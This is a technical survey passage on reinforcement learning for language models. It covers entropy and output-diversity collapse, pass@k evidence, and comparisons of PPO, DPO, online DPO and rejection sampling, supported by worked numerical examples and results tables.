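Luo and colleagues argue that entropy falls because the policy samples common tokens more often, but another of their results shows that frequency alone is not enough to lower it. In the example, 0.7 × 0.15 is about equal to 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.32, so the effects cancel if every token has the same advantage on average. Entropy falls when common tokens also tend to have higher advantages, as they usually do in a competent policy. This agrees with the mechanism that *PEAR* (2025) attributes to Cui and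 colleagues, in which updates to probable, high-advantage tokens steadily reduce entropy.

As the policy's output distribution narrows, the policy samples fewer rare tokens, so training makes fewer of the updates that could widen the distribution again.

PPO's clipping makes it harder for rare tokens to recover. With a clip range of 0.2, a good token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72% in one batch before its gradient stops, while a good token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

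### Entropy and performance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple curve to runs with verifiable rewards:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

R is the policy's performance, H is its entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, for example, performance is 26% at an entropy of 1, 47% at 0.5 and 58% at 0.1. It cannot exceed 60%, the value at zero entropy. On this account, performance rises only as entropy falls, so a run whose entropy collapses early can improve little further.

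A fitted curve doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement, since both could follow from the policy becoming more confident in good answers. Results from Luo and colleagues also suggest that the relationship between entropy and improvement isn't fixed. Their method holds entropy near a chosen level, and they report stable training for over 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models. On two years of AIME problems, it beat DAPO and other methods by 4% to 8% on average. The curve therefore seems to describe runs without entropy control better than it describes reinforcement learning in general.

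Low entropy can also make a policy overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse came with worse *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Evidence from preference tuning

In the standard early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tuned the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, and compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO on a learned reward. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much these differed in wording, meaning and logical content (whether statements contradicted one another).

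After PPO, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning, but their logical variety did not differ meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. When the researchers used the same reward model to select the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, variety in wording and meaning across posts stayed similar or increased, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss of variety.

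An important limit of the study is that initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures suit short texts and the tuned models wrote longer answers. PPO also improved quality, as judged by GPT-4, both on Reddit posts and on news articles unlike the training data.

GX-Chen and colleagues provide newer evidence, using a learned reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations and tested it on creative questions. The last two rows show their own method, MARA, with the usual (reverse) KL penalty and with a forward one, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's.

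| Method | Training reward | Score from another reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

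GRPO and RLOO reduced variety of meaning by about 12% but increased variety of wording. The number of distinct kinds of answer changed little relative to the standard error of about 0.25. Preference tuning can therefore narrow the output much less than the β example suggests, at least when a run stops well before the optimum.

Users do not need all the variety that training removes. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Shypula and colleagues found in 2025 that preference-tuned models keep more variety among their high-quality outputs. Supervised training can also narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's answers can be too similar or too varied compared with the target texts, depending on the model and dataset.

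Jiang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that tuned models of many families and sizes produce highly similar outputs. This comparison can't show that preference tuning is the cause, because developers also use much of the same pretraining data and sometimes train on outputs from one another's models.

### Strategy collapse

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied a loss of variety that ends in a loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen and Phi models with verifiable rewards, using GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with two kinds of divergence penalty. In all five cases, accuracy improved for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The models could also no longer use alternative methods, even when the researchers prompted for them.

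The paper groups completions into a *strategy* if reinforcing one also reinforces the others and they respond similarly to further updates. On MATH-500, these groups roughly matched recognisable solution methods. One theorem states that, under certain conditions, training concentrates nearly all probability for a problem on a single strategy. A second gives a minimum number of strategies needed to reach a given accuracy. The researchers conclude that collapse follows from the conflict between these two results.

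The conclusion is less certain than the observations. The minimum is for the number of strategies across the whole test set, and it includes an unspecified constant. A policy with one reliable method for each problem might still meet it, so narrowing to one method per problem would not necessarily reduce accuracy.

### Does reinforcement learning only concentrate existing abilities?

If training mainly shifts probability among answers the model could already produce, it might improve typical answers without extending what the model can do. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

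In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. According to the summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when given hundreds of attempts. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 70 of them on 80% of attempts and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 56%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 70%.

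A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing its most probable token, solved only after training. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. But the paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

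The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning. Some researchers argue that it cannot, because it only selects among token choices that the base model already makes. Others report that trained models outperform base models on complex tasks, though not on simple ones.

The first argument is weaker than it seems, because a softmax policy gives some probability to every token, which makes almost any solution possible in principle. If a solution needs five steps that each have a 1% chance, the base model finds it about once in 10 billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the policy finds it on about 3% of attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but a user would notice the improvement.

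*What Outcome RL Buys* counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight attempts at a problem and gets them all wrong. This separates a lack of knowledge from running out of tokens. The test still counts too many gains as new knowledge, since a model with a 5% chance of success fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. Even so, the paper concludes that training mostly helps models finish and answer reliably, and only rarely lets them solve new problems.

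*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. In its experiments, a run learned a new action after the action had succeeded in a certain number of groups, which the researchers could calculate before training. Suppose that number is 100 and each group has eight attempts. An action that succeeds on 1% of attempts needs about 1,300 groups, while one that succeeds on 0.01% needs about 125,000. In practice, then, what a run can learn depends on the action's starting probability and the amount of sampling, and longer training lets it learn rarer actions.

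The evidence suggests that current training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning can never add new ones. All these experiments used checkable answers, so they don't show how preference tuning affects the range of advice or stories a model can produce.

### Keeping variety during training

#### A higher upper clip limit

*DAPO* raises the upper clip limit from 0.20 to 0.28, which lets rare tokens recover faster. If a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit in each of ten batches, it rises to 12% instead of 6%.

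Luo and colleagues point out that the higher limit has almost no effect when each batch is used for only one update. The higher limit also applies to every rare token with a positive advantage, whether or not the token is useful. In Verma's search-agent runs, raising the limit was not enough by itself.

#### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the policy's entropy, H, to the objective. It can overshoot because the easiest way for the policy to raise its entropy is to produce nonsense. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 150,000 is right and the policy spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. Raising the wrong tokens' total share from 0.1% to 1% adds about 0.16 to the entropy per position, while choosing equally between two good words at every tenth position adds only 0.07 on average. That increase in wrong tokens also cuts the chance of a 100-token answer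 with no wrong tokens from 90% to 37%.

When rare tokens become more common, the policy samples and reinforces them more often, so entropy can rise uncontrollably as well as fall. Verma saw entropy collapse in the first version of the search agent and an "entropy-explosion trap" in the next two.

Newer methods are more selective. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage and treats it as a fixed number, so the optimiser doesn't increase entropy directly. *STARE* gives extra weight to the most surprising tokens in good answers, but only while average entropy is below a target. The target is another setting to choose, and the average can meet it even when entropy is too high at some positions and too low at others.

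#### The KL penalty

The usual KL penalty for dropping a method is small, although a stronger penalty should preserve variety in theory. If the reference model divides its answers equally between two methods and the policy keeps only one, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts about 0.035 points from the reward.

In ARMOR, Huang and colleagues resumed training with verifiable rewards from a run's best checkpoint, which also served as the reference model. Penalty coefficients of 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline in accuracy on new problems. A coefficient of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped further improvement. When Kirk and colleagues tuned models to preferences, a stronger penalty even reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. This contradicts the formula's prediction for the optimum, so their runs had probably not reached it.

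Forward KL penalizes dropping an answer much more heavily than reverse KL does, but GX-Chen and colleagues found that it did not reliably prevent collapse either. The strength of the penalty and the gaps between rewards mattered more than the direction of the KL.

#### Rewards for variety

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes methods that reward completions for being improbable, differing in meaning from one another, or sharing few tokens. Such a reward can favour ten wordings of one solution over two different solutions. It can also reward bad answers for being unusual unless developers apply it only to good ones.

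MARA applies this restriction directly. It chooses a score threshold τ and a common good answer z as an anchor, then replaces the reward of every answer that reaches the threshold with

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

MARA gives rarer good answers a higher reward, which exactly offsets their lower probability under the reference model. When this reward is combined with the usual KL penalty, the π_ref(y) terms cancel, so MARA amounts to an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers almost equally often. In the creative test, the forward-KL version produced the largest number of distinct kinds of answer and got the highest score from the second reward model.

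The method depends on a trustworthy threshold. A flawed reward model could score a strange answer too highly, and the method would then give that answer an extra reward for being rare. The second reward model's scores suggest that this did not happen on a large scale in the creative test, but they don't replace human judgments.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. This removes the advantage that frequently sampled outcomes have, and the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Applying the method to whole texts would be difficult, because a 300-token answer whose tokens each have a 50% chance has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Developers would first have to group answers into a manageable number of outcomes.

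#### Training for success over several attempts

Another option is to maximise pass@k directly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the objective and its gradient are

$$1-(1-p)^k,\qquad k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

With k = 8, the factor in front of the gradient is 5.6 when p is 5%, 0.06 when p is 50%, and almost zero when p is 90%. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and almost stops changing the model on a problem once at least one success in eight attempts is nearly certain. This leaves more probability for other answers, but it doesn't require successful attempts to use different methods. It also does little to improve reliability, which matters to a user who sees only one answer. The equivalent in preference tuning is to reward the best score in a group, which could also reward the completion whose score is most overestimated.

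### When narrow output is useful

Narrow output is often the aim. A question about a drug dose should get the same correct answer each time, and a program that reads a model's output needs a fixed format. When a user sees only one answer and one is clearly best, giving a worse one for the sake of variety does harm.

Variety is useful when people choose among several drafts, when a question has several defensible answers, or when a system combines many attempts. For example, if a policy is right on 60% of independent attempts, taking the majority answer of five raises its accuracy to 68%, but voting doesn't help if the policy always repeats its first answer.

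Developers would ideally make factual answers less varied and keep creative ones varied, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites 2025 work by Jain and colleagues which found that current methods cannot preserve variety selectively. Raising the sampling temperature is a poor substitute, because a temperature of 1.5 still leaves a ratio of 22,000 to 1 between two answers at about 790 to 1, while making every token in the answer more random.

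## Whether other methods avoid these difficulties

Most alternatives to PPO leave out the critic, the reward model, or the sampling of completions during training. DPO leaves out all three, which removes some of the five difficulties. Others remain because they come from the objective or the comparisons, and DPO keeps both.

### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy π* of the KL-regularised objective. Solving it for the reward gives

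$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The normalising constant Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two completions' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy being trained in place of π* and maximise the probability of the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

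This is the usual reward-model loss, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the score. That score is the policy's *implicit reward*, written r̂ below. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step of direct preference optimization pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. The weight on each step, σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

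Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 90% of the time and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log 9, or about 2.2. The ratio between the two answers' probabilities must grow by a factor of exp(2.2/0.1), about 3.5 billion. If the dataset contains only one judgment of the pair, as is common, no finite difference minimizes the loss, and training on that pair keeps increasing the difference, though more and more weakly.

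### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. It can therefore decrease while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) constructs an extreme case in which the reference model gives each of two answers 50% of the time and never gives a third. The dataset contains one comparison, which the first answer won. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the third 90% of the time and the second never minimises the DPO loss. The PPO objective rules this policy out because the KL penalty would be infinite for a policy that gives an answer the reference model never gives.

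The example shows what the loss permits, but training might not go there. If every answer had its own logit, a DPO step would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected one's equally and leave the third alone, so the preferred answer would always gain. In a neural network, answers share parameters. Suppose that training can change only how much the policy favours exclamation marks. The preferred answer has one, the rejected answer has two, and a third answer, which nobody compared, has none. At β = 0.1, training proceeds like this:

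| Change in logit per exclamation mark | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Uncompared answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.64 |
| −3 | 18% | 1% | 81% | 0.55 |

The loss falls throughout training, even though the preferred answer ends up less than half as likely as it was at the start. A reward model that scored answers only by their exclamation marks would also give the highest score to the answer that nobody compared. But a method that samples from the policy would at least produce that answer during training, so developers could notice it and ask people to compare it.

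Xu and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in a small network with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were not in the preference comparisons, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such responses too, but PPO's KL penalty kept them rare.

How often each pair is compared can also distort the result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests DPO on three answers. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the policy's average reward rose to 1.17. With 50 comparisons of one pair and 5 of each of the others, DPO ranked the answers in the wrong order, and the average reward fell to 0.895, below the starting policy's. A policy that cannot match every preference at once fits the most frequent comparisons best, and an inflexible reward model has the same weakness.

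### The five difficulties under DPO

DPO needs no reward model, but it still needs comparisons made by people or a judge, and mismatches between those comparisons and the policy still affect its results. Xu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a model fine-tuned on other data, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5%. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers much less helpful.

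DPO has far fewer settings than PPO. It needs no clip range, λ, critic or sampling temperature, but it still has a learning rate, a number of passes through the data and β. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that it does not need significant tuning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, spent a lot of time tuning DPO to make a comparison fair, and report much higher scores for it than earlier papers did. Tuning DPO therefore seems worthwhile, and each trial takes less compute because it needs no sampling.

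β also affects how much the other settings matter. In the 90% example, the weight on the pair falls to 0.10 when the log-ratios differ by 22. At β = 0.01, the same difference leaves the weight at about 0.45. The loss then does little to slow the policy, so the learning rate and the length of training largely determine how far it moves.

Collapse should be less likely with DPO, because the data are fixed and one bad update does not spoil the next batch. The mismatch between sampling and training software also disappears, since DPO can compute every probability in its loss with the training program. But DPO can still ruin a model. When Xu and colleagues used it to train Code Llama with 34 billion parameters on correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems, the model's success rate fell from 15.2% to zero after one pass through the data, and it wrote many meaningless snippets of code.

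DPO has one advantage in measurement, since developers can compute its loss on held-out pairs, as in ordinary supervised learning. This loss measures whether the policy ranks other people's answers correctly, but not whether its own answers are good, as the exclamation-mark example illustrates. Over-optimization also remains possible. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO reaches by exploiting a flawed reward model also minimises the DPO loss. But DPO produces no separate reward curve, and developers have to sample the policy's answers as an extra step if they want to see them.

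DPO can keep learning after the policy's own answers have become alike, because the paired answers in its dataset still differ, but it depends more on the variety and quality of that dataset. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO on 14 preference datasets. The model averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks before DPO and between 51.5 and 61.0 afterwards, depending on the dataset. The two worst datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare models, and the resulting models did badly on safety. More data did not reliably help. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, did as well as a dataset 17 times its size. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise reports that a small mixture of selected pairs did better than larger single datasets.

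None of this protects the variety of the policy's output, since DPO aims at the same optimum as PPO.

### Head-to-head comparisons of DPO and PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO matched or exceeded PPO on summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Two studies in 2024 found that PPO performed better.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. In the table, *iterative DPO* means that the policy generated new answers and a reward model or a set of program tests labelled them before another round of DPO. The programming rows show the share of problems solved.

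| Test | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | Not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition problems, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On general dialogue, PPO's lead was smaller. GPT-4 preferred its answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties.

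The reward in the programming experiments was verifiable, because it depended on passing tests. The results also show how much PPO depends on its settings. With batches of 64 and no normalisation of the advantages, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the supervised model or iterative DPO, and a team that had stopped there would have concluded that DPO was better. Normalising the advantages raised the share solved to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy to 44.4%.

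Ivison and colleagues used learned rewards and found a much smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2 with PPO and DPO on five datasets, using the same comparisons for both methods. PPO did better on all five, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points on programming, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Changing the dataset could move DPO's average by more than 9 points, so the dataset mattered far more than the algorithm.

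A better reward model helped PPO less than one might expect. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data raised accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the average over all benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8.

#### Newer and broader comparisons

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares many algorithms in one code base by training Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, so this comparison concerns math problems with checkable answers rather than human preferences. SimPO, in the last row, is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens.

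| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| A GRPO variant | 58.0% | Not run |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Li concludes that rankings reverse with scale. The order of the offline methods does change, but the study does not cover reinforcement learning at 7 billion parameters. Much of the difference seems to come from how the models formatted their answers. Reading the answers more leniently lowered SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters by 4.9 points and raised that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9, which would leave them less than a point apart. The methods also shared a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which may suit some better than others.

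Five of the methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, but by 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems. This is further evidence that the choice of algorithm mainly affected performance on the kind of task the models were trained on.

Li also tested 20 versions of DPO, with five runs each. None of the 19 variants was significantly better than the original after correction for multiple comparisons. One variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points higher, so the result is better read as a lack of proof that variants help than as evidence that they are all equivalent.

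Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, but at a single model size. Li describes it as covering 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs. None of these studies settles which method works better for preference tuning on models as large as today's leading ones.

### Why sampling from the current policy helps

PPO differs from DPO in several ways at once, so Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training using the DPO loss for both. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. All other settings were the same.

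Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human comparisons.

This is puzzling, because neither training a reward model nor sampling from the policy adds any information about human preferences beyond what is already in the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward model and policy can represent the same set of reward functions. One of these assumptions must fail in practice.

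One explanation is *coverage*. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset, so it may miss drift elsewhere. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods therefore need comparisons covering a wider range of answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes, but still found a gap when they used the same form of regularisation in both versions.

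Another possibility is that extra samples make the optimisation easier. More samples should then help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. A third possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from comparisons of many models' answers, but online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons involved summaries from a single model.

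Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, the *generation–verification gap*. Recognising a good summary may take a simpler rule than writing one. The reward model can learn this simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under it, whereas offline DPO has to find the right policy among all possible ones. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Separate reward models also predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

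Their explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this in two ways:

- With two-word summaries, writing is almost as simple as judging. Online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- With ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary, a judge has to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

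Both results fit the theory, but the second has another plausible explanation. A reward model without access to the human-written summary will score new summaries inaccurately, and training on inaccurate scores should not help under any theory. The test therefore better supports the weaker claim that online training helps when the reward model can rank the policy's own answers.

Results on whether judging is easier than generating vary with the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found a robust gap between the two, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites work that found no gap on factual questions, and other work in which models generated better than they verified. If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training should therefore help less with some factual tasks. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, PPO had its largest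 advantage in programming and none in factual knowledge. This is consistent with the theory, although their experiment wasn't designed to test it.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online learning may often give better results, but argues that offline methods deserve further work, especially ones that go beyond the original DPO loss.

### Online DPO, rejection sampling and other changes

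#### Online DPO

Online DPO keeps the simple loss but needs a reward model or judge to label the new answers, so the first difficulty returns. However, the comparisons stay close to what the policy currently produces. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes several earlier studies in which collecting new pairs in rounds worked much better than standard DPO. It also cites a result in which a semi-online version beat the fully online one, so developers may not need new samples at every step.

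Choosing the best and worst of 25 completions reduces the problem of near-ties. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these two differ by about 3.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random completions. But the highest score is also the most likely to be an overestimate. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that the method can learn only from what the policy produces. If a good kind of answer makes up 1% of the policy's output, 25 samples include it only 22% of the time.

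#### Rejection sampling

*Rejection sampling* generates several completions from the policy, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the policy to imitate it. SuperHF, a version by Mukobi and colleagues, typically samples 16 completions, keeps the top one, takes a single supervised step with a KL penalty, and repeats.

Mukobi and colleagues swept over many settings with models based on LLaMA-7B, for a total of 100 runs. Of the PPO runs, 37% diverged, while no SuperHF run did. The average reward rose in 85.4% of the SuperHF runs but only 15.0% of the PPO runs. The sweeps included settings that a developer would soon reject, so 37% is not the failure rate of a normal recipe, and the software dates from 2023. Still, the result shows that training with supervised steps was much less sensitive to bad settings, though it took longer.

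Rejection sampling never trains the model to make an answer less likely, so it avoids the risk of moving probability towards answers nobody has scored. However, it still relies on the reward model to pick the best answer. When all 16 completions are equally good, RLOO would teach the model almost nothing, but rejection sampling trains it to imitate whichever completion the reward model overrates.

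#### Other optimisers and rewards

RLOO and GRPO remove only the critic, so with a learned reward, the reward model's problems remain.

Brown and colleagues kept the critic and replaced PPO's clipped objective with a squared-error loss. Their method, KLQ, reached about the same reward as PPO with 1-billion-parameter policies, and a language-model judge consistently preferred KLQ's answers. This suggests that the clipped objective is not essential, but KLQ still needs a reward model and sampling.

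Verifiable rewards remove the learned reward model and much of the over-optimization, but not the other difficulties. They cannot replace preference data for qualities that no program can check, such as tact or good writing style.

### The methods compared

The entries for collapse are the least certain, because few studies count failed runs.

| Method | Reward model first | Many settings | Collapse | Misleading measurements | Varied completions |
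|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Needed | Most | Possible | Reward can mislead | Needed |
| RLOO or GRPO with a learned reward | Needed | Fewer, but group size matters | Possible | Reward can mislead | Needed for every prompt |
| DPO | Not needed | Few, but β and learning rate matter | Less likely | Held-out loss can mislead | Needed in the dataset |
| Online DPO | Needed, or a judge | Some | Possible | Reward can mislead | Needed |
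| Rejection sampling | Needed | Some | Less likely | Reward can mislead | Needed |
| RLOO or GRPO with a verifiable reward | Not needed | Fewer, but group size matters | Possible, especially in long runs | More reliable for what the program checks | Needed, with right and wrong answers |

### What recent recipes use

Developers often combine these methods, as in the recipes for Tülu 3 and Meta's chat characters.

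*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, includes a stage of reinforcement learning with a learned reward to make open-ended responses concise, helpful and harmless. The team used a learned reward because, in their view, no program can reliably verify such responses. They scored the policy's own completions with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, instead of training one. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, but training did not use the human labels.

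The team also tried prompts from HelpSteer3, which cover more kinds of task. The reward model could not score answers to them reliably, so the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

The recipe also lowers the scores of overlong answers, but only when their original scores are positive. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so how often this penalty applies depends partly on where the reward model happens to put zero. A developer who switched reward models would have to check the penalty again.
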